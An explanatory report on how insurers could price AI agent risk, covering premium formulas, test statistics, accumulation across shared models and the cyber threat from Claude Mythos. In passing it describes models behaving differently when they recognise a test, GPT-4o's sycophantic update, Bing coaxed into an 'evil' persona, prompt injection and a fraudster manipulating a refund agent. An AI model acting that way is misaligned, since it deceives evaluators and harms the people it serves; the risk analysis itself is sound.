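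Trout and colleagues would like insurers to eventually rely less on policyholders to report changes. They point to cyber insurance, where automated scans can assess a company's security from outside in minutes and some insurers receive data from cloud providers. For AI, the cloud company or model provider could tell the insurer which model version a policyholder uses, whether its content filters are on and how often they block requests. It could also report how often an agent takes high-impact actions, such as financial transactions. If a customer service agent began to give financial advice, the insurer could notice the change in summary data about the agent's outputs long before renewal.

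Continuous monitoring for insurers is still mostly a proposal. A July 2026 paper whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurer QBE recommended that insurers "begin partnering" with model providers, which suggests that such arrangements were not yet established practice. Compliance software is closer to being ready. Drata (2026) describes a product that continuously monitors a company's controls and collects evidence for AIUC-1 certification. The company could share those records with its insurer, but monitoring for certification does not by itself give the insurer access. Harbor, a startup, wants to both monitor AI agents and insure the remaining risk, which would avoid this problem.

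A model provider's data would also leave out much of what an insurer needs. The provider may be able to count the refunds issued by an airline's AI agent, but it cannot tell which ones were wrong without the airline's booking records and refund rules. Usage data could greatly improve the estimate of exposure and show whether safeguards are switched on, but to learn the error rate, the insurer would still have to test the agent or have someone check a sample of its decisions.

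## How is a test result turned into a premium?

An agent's test results and the amount a customer uses it give an insurer two of the numbers it needs to set a premium. The other numbers come from other sources, and some are little better than guesses.

### The formula

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

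The first three terms give the expected loss, where "probability" means the frequency of losses per unit of exposure. The next three are multipliers, so a value of 1 leaves the premium unchanged and 1.2 raises it by 20%.

| Term | What it covers | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of a loss | Red teaming can find the worst things a system will do |
| Probability | Losses per task | Performance evaluations can estimate failures per task, but not how many failures cause a loss |
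| Exposure | The number of tasks | Nothing |
| System features | Safeguards and design | A check that the safeguards work |
| Sector | The industry in which the system operates | Nothing |
| Accumulation loading | The chance that one cause hits many policyholders at once | Little, if the insurer tests one customer at a time |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium the insurer keeps as profit | Nothing |

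To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues suggest using data on losses that did not involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and insurers already have claims data on employees.

Current measures of exposure are much cruder than the usage tracking that Trout and colleagues want. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, insurers that add AI coverage to ordinary technology E&O policies set the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing the AI.

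The system features term lets an underwriter reward safeguards whose effect is hard to quantify. Trout and colleagues give the example of defences against prompt injection. Some try to detect hostile instructions, but a creative attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, separate an agent's instructions from the data it reads, which gives a firmer guarantee. An underwriter must avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the insurer tested the finished product with its filters on, the filters have already lowered the measured failure rate, and a further discount for them would make the premium too low.

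The insurer would also have to add its expenses, which the formula leaves out. The formula works for only one kind of failure at a time. A wrong refund and a data leak have different rates and costs, so the insurer would need to calculate the expected loss for each and add them up.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent fails 5 of 5,000 simulated tasks, a rate of 0.1%, and will perform a million tasks in the coming year. The insurer assumes that one failure in 200 leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $20,000. It can then expect 1,000 failures, five claims and $100,000 in losses.

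The insurer applies three multipliers: 0.9 because the customer can usually recover mistaken payments (which the tests did not measure), 1.2 because the agent works in financial services, and 1.1 for accumulation risk. Together they raise the $100,000 to $118,800. If 25% of the premium goes to expenses and 5% to profit, the insurer divides by 0.7 and charges about $170,000.

However, five failures are not many. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, and the premium varies with it:

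| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million tasks | 320 | 1,000 | 2,330 |
| Claims | 1.6 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Expected loss | $32,000 | $100,000 | $233,000 |
| Premium | $55,000 | $170,000 | $396,000 |

A nervous insurer might charge close to the high end, so in this example the uncertainty from a small test could more than double the price. Gallagher Re is concerned that insurers will load premiums for uncertainty instead of actual risk and so raise costs for everyone (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

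More tests would narrow the range for the expected loss. If the agent failed 50 of 50,000 tasks, the range would be $74,000 to $132,000. But this range reflects only uncertainty about the failure rate. The expected loss also depends on the share of failures that lead to claims, which simulated tasks can't measure. If that share is one in 100 instead of one in 200, the expected loss doubles. After the first few thousand tests, the insurer would probably learn more by finding out what happened after the customer's past mistakes.

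### When every test passes

If the agent had passed all 5,000 tests, the best estimate of its failure rate would be zero. An insurer would still have to charge for the risk, because an agent with a low failure rate can easily pass 5,000 tests by luck.

If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *r*, and the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of passing them all is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). For 5,000 tests that is 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million tasks. With the same assumptions about claims, the expected loss could be as high as $60,000.

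The factor of three depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper about estimating how many records in a database match a description, uses 90% confidence, which gives 2.3/*n*. At 90% confidence, the limit would be 460 failures.

A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety when someone can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-stage task. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

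Similar reasoning applies to fraud. A fraudster who wants a false refund might have to pass an identity check, get the agent to accept a fake receipt and then change the bank account. If each refusal forces the fraudster to start again, a clean red-teaming result is fairly reassuring. It is much less reassuring if the fraudster can stay logged in and retry the last step all day.

### Failures too rare to sample

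The most expensive failures may never appear in testing. Suppose the same agent also has a one-in-10-million chance per task of causing a $5 million loss. At a million tasks a year, this adds $500,000 to the expected annual loss, five times as much as all the ordinary mistakes. Yet 5,000 tests would have a 99.95% chance of missing this failure. The agent would have to pass 30 million tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million.

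*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on school maths problems with an evaluation size of a million. On one type of problem, a small open model from OpenAI failed 0.025% of the time and a specialist maths model 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. For models with no observed failures, the upper limit on the failure rate was still about five in a million. A maths answer takes seconds to check, whereas a simulated refund dispute might need a long conversation and a judge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

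Researchers are trying to estimate rare risks from fewer test questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as questions are added. When this trend was extended from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That could be accurate enough for a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard, but for an insurer, a tenfold error is the difference between a premium of $170,000 and one of $1.7 million.

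*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates testing on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare failure. This makes the estimates more efficient, but the method uses the model's internal workings to choose which answers to pursue. An insurer of a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would normally have no access to those workings.

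All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. They applied their method to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. That limit is still high, and an underwriter has no cost estimate for a failure nobody has thought of.

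A policy limit of $1 million per claim would reduce the amount that the rare $5 million failure adds to the insurer's expected loss from $500,000 to $100,000. The customer would bear the loss above the limit.

### Pricing an agent's actions

A pass rate treats an agent that nearly deleted a database in the same way as one that only read some files. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes to price the agent's individual actions, using its trace, the log of every tool it used and message it sent. It calls this "trace-economic underwriting". The calculation has four steps:

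1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. Fixed rules score each action on five things: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The first score multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
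3. A risk score for the whole task combines the average action score (60%) with the average of the riskiest fifth of actions (40%). An S-shaped curve converts this score, *R*, into a probability of failure, 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
4. The insurer multiplies that probability by the likely cost for this customer, after the deductible, the policy limit and a discount for losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent.

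In the paper's example, a coding agent repairs how some software reads dates and then updates a live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything. The repair has a risk score of 0.081, and the database update, which the agent makes without a trial run, scores 0.621. The overall score is 0.290, which gives a 22.1% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

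The premium is the expected loss plus 5%, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (an average of $18,327), and $50 for administration. For a single task, this comes to $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Few customers would pay that when they could run a trial on a copy of the database. The paper's rules would also allow an insurer to require a check before the update, which seems a much better use of the score than setting a premium.

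The example also shows how much the price depends on modelling choices. It uses only the riskiest action, although the paper's general loss model averages the riskiest fifth, which here means two actions. Averaging the two would cut the probability of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800 for the same agent behaviour.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, pricing from traces had an average error of $569 per task, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer the same. The simulation's design made this result almost inevitable. For each task, the researchers drew a hidden probability of failure, generated the trace by adding a little noise to it, and then measured how well the trace predicted the loss implied by that same probability. A real agent's chance of failing may be much harder to estimate from its trace.

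The evidence from real traces is weaker. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, so it would rank a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs did only slightly better, at 0.676. An expert who reviewed 300 of the paper's labels left 295 unchanged, but saw the suggested labels first, and the review did not test whether the dollar amounts were right. The paper acknowledges these limits and presents its results as evidence for comparing pricing policies, not as final rates.

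Some of the paper's findings don't depend on the exact numbers. The simulated customers ranged from firms with about $2,000 of assets exposed to the agent to financial firms with $250,000, so a flat price made the first group heavily subsidise the second. Accurate pricing also wasn't enough to keep the insurer solvent. With the 30% loading used in the database example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios, before counting any outside capital or reinsurance. According to the paper, an insurer can price an agent this way only if the agent has a defined job with limited permissions, because otherwise its past traces are a poor guide to its future behaviour.

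*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar conversion from behaviour to losses on a larger scale. An agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in isolated workspaces, software checked the results, and a fixed set of rules converted the failures into dollar losses for 300 simulated firms. This shows that a pipeline from test to price can run without much human labour. But both papers rely on assumptions to convert failures into money, which is the step insurers know least about.

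### Why a test score might not predict losses

The mix of tasks in the test may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of disputed refunds and 0.05% of routine ones. If half the test cases are disputes, it will fail 0.53% of them overall. If only 5% of real requests are disputes, it will fail just under 0.1% of those requests, so a premium based on the raw score would be more than five times too high. Li and colleagues show how to correct for this by weighting each test case by how common it is in real use. But the insurer must know the real mix, and a company launching its first agent may have only its human staff's records.

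A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to see how well simulated use before release predicted the rate of misbehaviour afterwards. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes. An insurer could ask for a similar study comparing predicted and actual error rates for the customer's own agent. However, the study excluded conversations with attached files, which would be the most relevant ones for an agent that works on invoices.

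Developers can tune a system to the test. According to Rosanes, Gallagher Re warns that the tests used to evaluate models increasingly shape those models, which can inflate the models' scores. A premium discount would give companies another reason to tune their systems this way.

A repeated test can make an agent look safer than it is, even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose the customer in the worked example fixes all five failures and runs the same 5,000 tests again. The agent now passes every one, but the rule of three no longer applies, because the tasks aren't new. If the five failures were all of different kinds, a standard statistical method called the Good–Turing estimator would put the rate of failures of kinds not yet seen at 5 in 5,000, the same 0.1% the insurer started with. The repairs fixed five real problems, but each was probably rare, and many more like them could remain.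 An insurer should therefore base the premium on results from a fresh set of tasks.

Updates can also make a score out of date, so Gallagher Re wants evaluators to keep testing models as they change. The broker also worries about evaluators' access to models. Its global head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, points out that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos kept one of the most capable models from the people insurers rely on to evaluate it. If a customer has access, its insurer could still test the finished product, but would struggle to compare the result with anyone else's.

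The most uncertain step is estimating how many failures lead to claims. In the worked example, the assumed rate of one claim per 200 failures affects the premium as much as the failure rate does, and it could be wrong by far more. The claim rate also depends on who notices the mistake. A customer whom an airline's agent wrongly refuses may complain or sue, while one who receives $200 too much will probably keep quiet. A liability policy would pay for some of the wrongful refusals but none of the overpayments. A policy that covers the airline's own losses might have to pay for both, if the airline ever finds the overpayments. The same failure rate would therefore lead to different premiums under the two policies.

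### Discounts and rating schedules

Insurers often give discounts for safeguards without measuring exactly how much each one reduces losses. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security, such as requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

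Test scores could support discounts like these only with a very large number of tests. To base a 25% discount on failure rates, an insurer would have to distinguish an agent that fails 0.075% of the time from one that fails 0.1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need to run roughly 220,000 independent tests on each agent. With 5,000 tests each, the better agent could easily get the worse score. A discount for a specific safeguard, such as a cap on payments, is easier to justify because an underwriter can confirm that the cap exists and work out what it prevents.

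Fire insurance has a more developed system. Trout and colleagues want to imitate its fire scores for AI agents. These scores come from the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which evolved from a 1915 grading schedule. Property insurers charge less in places with better fire scores, which gives a town a reason to improve its water supply or train its firefighters. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes.

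Trout and colleagues say the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That finding is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show how accurately the scores predict an insurer's claims. A score for AI agents would also go out of date faster than one for fire protection, because a defence against prompt injection may stop working within months.

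### Correcting the price with claims

An insurer can adjust a test-based price before it has perfect data. Actuaries routinely blend a starting estimate with data from new claims, and give that data more weight as it accumulates.

In the worked example, the tests implied five claims per million tasks. The insurer might give that estimate about as much weight as a record of 400,000 insured tasks, which would include two claims at this rate. If the customer then makes only two claims in its first million tasks, the combined record is four claims in 1.4 million tasks, or 2.9 per million, and the expected loss falls from $100,000 to about $57,000. If the insurer instead had data from ten similar customers, with 20 claims in 10 million tasks, the estimate would fall to 2.1 per million, and the original tests would hardly affect it.

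The failure rate behind these claims may be out of date by the time the insurer has counted them, particularly if a claim takes years to settle. The share of failures that become claims may change more slowly, because it depends on customers, contracts and courts as much as on the model. If 1,000 expected failures led to two claims instead of five, the insurer could assume one claim per 500 failures and apply that to the next version's test results. This would require keeping at least part of the test the same.

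No published study seems to link AI test scores to paid claims. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that underwriters need a validated chain from a measurable signal to loss frequency, then to severity, then to portfolio losses. He has not seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* says that histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist, so it simulates losses instead. Insurers may have private results, but the market is so small that these probably wouldn't show much about whether test scores predict claims.

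If customers with good test scores make 5 claims per 100 policies a year and customers with poor scores make 10, researchers would need only about 470 policies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare customers with similar usage, because an agent that handles more tasks will tend to produce more claims, whatever its score. No AI insurer has reported having that many comparable customers, so several would probably have to pool their test results as well as their claims data.

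## Can one AI model cause losses on many policies at once?

If hundreds of an insurer's customers use the same AI model, one fault in it could lead all of them to make claims in the same week. The insurer can therefore lose heavily even after testing a customer's agent thoroughly. This is called accumulation risk, and it can make cover unaffordable even when the average loss is small.

### The cost of a shared cause

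Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. Its expected claims are $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. If a single cause triggers all the losses together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other, so the standard deviation is about $100 million.

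Real portfolios probably fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes that each policy has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own, plus a 0.1% chance of an event that causes a loss on all 1,000 policies.

| | Independent losses | A tenth of the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $32 million | $100 million |
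| Claims in a once-in-200-years loss | $19 million | $18 million | $1 billion |

Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the loss in the last row. With independent losses, the insurer needs about $9 million beyond its expected claims. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, each premium rises by $900. With one shared cause, the insurer needs $990 million, which adds $99,000 to each premium on top of the $10,000 expected loss. Few customers would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Leung and colleagues similarly conclude that a premium large enough to cover the worst correlated loss from a widely used model would be more than any customer would plausibly pay.

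The middle case, in which a tenth of the risk is shared, is easier to overlook. The standard deviation becomes ten times as large, but the once-in-200-years loss hardly changes because the shared event happens only once in 1,000 years on average. The insurer could therefore satisfy its regulator and still go bankrupt when the event happens.

### What policyholders have in common

The most obvious shared cause is the model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for businesses' access to models. Elsewhere they call this a share of deployments, which may be different, and neither is a share of insured losses. If each company has an independent 1% chance of a failure that hits all its customers, an insurer that splits its policies evenly across the three only reduces the standard deviation of its losses from $100 million to $57 million.

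Trout and colleagues mention two things that reduce the danger. Each company runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup helps a lot in an outage, which everybody notices, but much less if the model keeps running and starts to give worse answers.

Policyholders also share the technology around the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed confidential customer records. A weakness common to all models, or to the protocols that connect them to other software, could affect even more agents. Trout and colleagues say that researchers have only demonstrated attacks on such common weaknesses, and that none has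 caused a major loss, which they credit partly to rapid patching.

A model can also become unavailable without any technical fault. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube, uses Claude Fable 5 as an example. The model was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its shutdown, and it returned on 1 July after weeks of negotiations. All its users lost access at once, however careful each had been.

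Some causes of loss would affect customers of every provider, so spreading policies across different models would not protect an insurer against them. For example, if an appeals court ruled that companies are liable for a kind of AI error they had not been liable for before, expected claims would rise on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues note that US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because insurers had not predicted changes in legal doctrine.

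AI agents can also trigger failures in one another. Trout and colleagues compare the possible results to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices plunge within minutes. In their small example from early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out. Testing one customer's agent in isolation could not reveal such a loop. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people in the world study these failures full time.

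They judge that accumulation risk from AI agents is currently low or manageable because most deployments are still narrow, but they expect this to change quickly. AIUC benefits from the view that current risk is low or manageable, because it needs other companies' capital to back the cover it sells. That view is also consistent with the lack of any large shared loss so far.

Insurers would find it hard to check whether one model could cause losses on many policies, because they don't know how much of the business they insure depends on each model. According to Laux and colleagues, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. An outage might barely affect a firm that uses Claude to summarise documents, but stop all sales at a firm that uses it to take orders.

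Silent cover makes the total even harder to calculate. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND Corporation researchers examined insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market has declared no position on AI losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in September the insurer AXA XL listed an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios that could each involve different policies, but did not specify which policies. A single failure might therefore lead to claims under a customer's cyber, E&O and AI policies. An insurer that adds up only its AI policies would underestimate what it could lose.

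### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more flattering and agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic enough to reinforce people's delusions. The change was deliberate and involved no attack or outage. Trout and colleagues use it as an example of how a change at one provider can spread to many businesses, but they don't link it to any insured losses.

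A week of worse behaviour by a model may add little to an insurer's claims for the year. If an update doubled every customer's rate of claims for one week, the year's claims would rise by only 2%. To double the year's claims, the update would have to make claims more than 50 times as frequent during that week. An agent that normally grants one undeserved refund in 1,000 would have to grant about one in 20. That could happen if an update made the model too eager to please, but such an update would be unusually bad.

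The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more it costs. An insurer that tested each agent on one day every quarter would have only about a one-in-13 chance of testing a particular agent during the week of a faulty update. It would be more likely to catch the fault if it pooled test results from all its customers. One agent's mistakes might look like bad luck, but if 40 agents on the same model all got worse on the same day, the model would be the fairly obvious cause.

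Leung and colleagues see some protection against shared failures in Munich Re's performance guarantees. Each guarantee has its own limit, premiums grow with the volume of use, and vendors report regularly on performance, which could help Munich Re notice a cluster of failures early. These features reduce the cost of a shared failure but do not make the losses independent.

### Low limits and upstream exclusions

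For now, insurers control accumulation mainly by setting low policy limits and excluding failures of the upstream model, the one the customer's product is built on. Trout and colleagues call these measures "blunt (but effective)".

Leung and colleagues describe the maximum loss from a widely used model as unbounded, because the number of users keeps growing. An insurer can still calculate its own maximum loss by adding up the limits on its policies. But low limits on each policy are not enough, because an insurer with 200 policies of $50 million each could owe $10 billion if one failure exhausted them all. It also needs to cap the total coverage it sells to customers of any one provider. To do that, it must know which provider each customer uses and update its records as customers switch.

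An upstream exclusion removes the shared loss from the policy altogether. Some of these exclusions apply only to large outages at the model provider, which seems a sensible way to target accumulation. Trout and colleagues also consider it workable to exclude false outputs and systemic defects that originate in the model. Excluding false outputs could remove much of the cover the customer wants, because they very often originate in the model.

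It would also be hard to apply. Suppose an airline's agent tells a traveller that she can claim a refund within 90 days, when the real limit is 30. The claims adjuster would have to find out whether the model invented the figure or the airline's own system was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Give the same question to the bare model, without the airline's software around it.
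- See whether the agent had looked up an outdated document.
- Read the agent's instructions for anything that put inappropriate pressure on the model, such as an order always to give an answer.
- If the airline trained the model further on its own data, check that data for mistakes.

Each check requires a record of what the agent received and did. If the airline didn't keep logs, the adjuster would have to rely mostly on the airline's own account. Even with logs, the adjuster may not be able to reproduce what the agent did, because the provider may have retired that version of the model, and a model can answer the same question differently the second time. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify such an investigation, but think insurers should require the records anyway. They warn that without records, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the contract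 to the claims process.

The wording must also define what counts as one loss. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent underpay 10,000 customers by $100 each, and the policy has a deductible of $1,000 per claim. The insurer pays nothing if each underpayment is a separate claim, but $999,000 if they all count as one. Insurers have fought over this before. According to Trout and colleagues, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses were close together in time and place, which helps little when the same error appears in 30 countries over several months. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that AI policies specify what links losses together, such as a single bad dataset.

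### Claude Mythos Preview and cyber insurance

Upstream exclusions don't protect an insurer when criminals use AI to attack its customers, some of whom may not use AI at all. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. A model this capable could make ordinary claims more frequent across a cyber insurer's whole portfolio. It could also make a catastrophe more likely, if an attacker used a single flaw in common software against many customers. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Mythos AI and what it means for insurers* warns that customers may have less time to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it.

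Insurers rely partly on catastrophe modellers, companies whose software estimates losses from events such as hurricanes and large cyberattacks. One of them responded soon after the announcement. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives the odds that an insurer's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) will turn out worse than planned over a year:

| Rise in loss ratio | Chance in CyberCube's model |
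|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25% |
| 20 percentage points | 10% |
| 30 percentage points | Low single digits |

According to CyberCube, loss ratios in US cyber insurance rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, after the discovery of a serious software flaw called BlueKeep and the rapid spread of ransomware sold as a service. For an insurer that had planned to pay out half its premiums in claims, a rise of that size would mean paying 60% more than planned. Insurers as a whole did not recognise how bad the year had been until they saw the annual accounts in early 2020.

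The odds in the table come from CyberCube's existing settings, not from a new estimate of the effect of Mythos. For clients who want to assume more attacks, CyberCube recommends the "High" frequency mode already in its catastrophe model. As evidence of the danger, it cites Anthropic's own claims and urgent meetings held by the US Treasury and the Bank of England, but no test results.

Later in 2026, CyberCube published new scenarios in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux and colleagues. The report sorts AI losses into six families of events, from copyright disputes to failures of the AI supply chain. It includes a blank grid of these families against 11 types of policy, for each insurer to fill in. This could help an insurer find cover it didn't know it was providing. Although the subtitle mentions a framework for "quantifying" the risk, the report gives no probabilities or expected losses for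 the six families.

Insurers disagreed about how serious the threat was. In June, the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) described underwriters moving towards actively monitoring their customers' security and partnering with security companies. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reported that Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive, argued the same month that the media had exaggerated the threat. Public accounts of the market's response describe more monitoring and new scenarios, but little new policy wording aimed at Mythos.

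In October, Sellers (2026) reported in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper despite repeated warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan. Insurers may have ignored the warnings, but they may also expect defenders to benefit as much as attackers, or be unable to raise prices while competitors are cutting theirs. CyberCube points out that falling prices make a worse loss ratio more likely, because the same claims consume a larger share of the premiums.

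Raising every premium may not be the best response. Trout and colleagues compared the largest US cyber insurers during the surge in ransomware. Between 2019 and 2020, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quarter of these insurers widened from 53 percentage points to 74. They think pricing differences alone cannot explain this, and credit insurers that chose customers carefully and required security measures.

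A study published by the reinsurer Swiss Re in September concluded that extreme cyber accumulation exceeds what private companies can carry, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. The Geneva Association (2023) found that insurers widely used cyber accumulation models to assess risk but had only partly built them into their underwriting and capital decisions. It advised against relying too heavily on the figures from one model or even several.

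### What the government tests showed

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran independent tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released weeks later. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) report the results in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin on risks to the financial system that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published in July. The institute uses 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of attempts at the expert level, more than any earlier model, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%. The institute also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and both completed it at least once.

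These results suggest that keeping Mythos from the public gave insurers little time, since a second company soon had a model with similar abilities. But like other capability scores, a pass rate of 68.6% does not measure how often claims occur, and the testers had planted the flaws in the short tasks.

Aldasoro and colleagues also report that about ten critical software vulnerabilities were published per day from 2022 to 2025, compared with almost 20 per day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They caution that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. It is unclear whether the extra discoveries will raise or lower claims, because an insured company that updates its software promptly may become safer, while one a year behind now has more known flaws for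 attackers to use.

Insurers can learn more from the speed of change. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the first rate, capabilities would grow almost threefold during a one-year policy, and at the second, almost sixfold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about 15 cyber benchmarks and finds Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. Losses may not grow at the same rate as capabilities, but an insurer that fixes a price for 12 months should allow for attackers having much better tools by the end.

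### From a test score to a cyber loss

A few researchers have tried to convert cyber capabilities into expected damage. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated:

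expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This has the same structure as an insurer's calculation of expected loss, with the first three terms giving the frequency of successful attacks and the last giving the severity. The method has three main stages:

1. The researchers estimated every term for a world in which attackers made little or no use of AI, from past cases and data on cyber threats. An outside expert reviewed each scenario.
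2. They asked how each term would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find.
3. They ran many random simulations, drawing on the range of each estimate, to obtain a distribution of annual damage.

Nine cybersecurity experts provided the second-stage estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Asking them about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

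The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by top state hackers. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method, so insurers should not take it as evidence that AI makes large companies safer.

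The estimates also depended heavily on which experts made them. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage was far higher, in places more than ten times as high. The formula multiplies four terms, so modest disagreements about each term can produce large differences in the result. If AI raises each term by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles, and if it raises each by 50%, the damage is about five times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts see where their views differ.

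In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's explanation of the work, a critic doubted that one can infer much about Mythos Preview's likely impact from benchmark scores. The researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said they were adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and incident reports. The critic also argued that a profitable attack would attract more attackers and that heavy losses would make defenders spend more. The risk model omits both effects because it treats its terms as independent. The first effect should particularly worry an insurer, because claims would become more frequent as they became more expensive.

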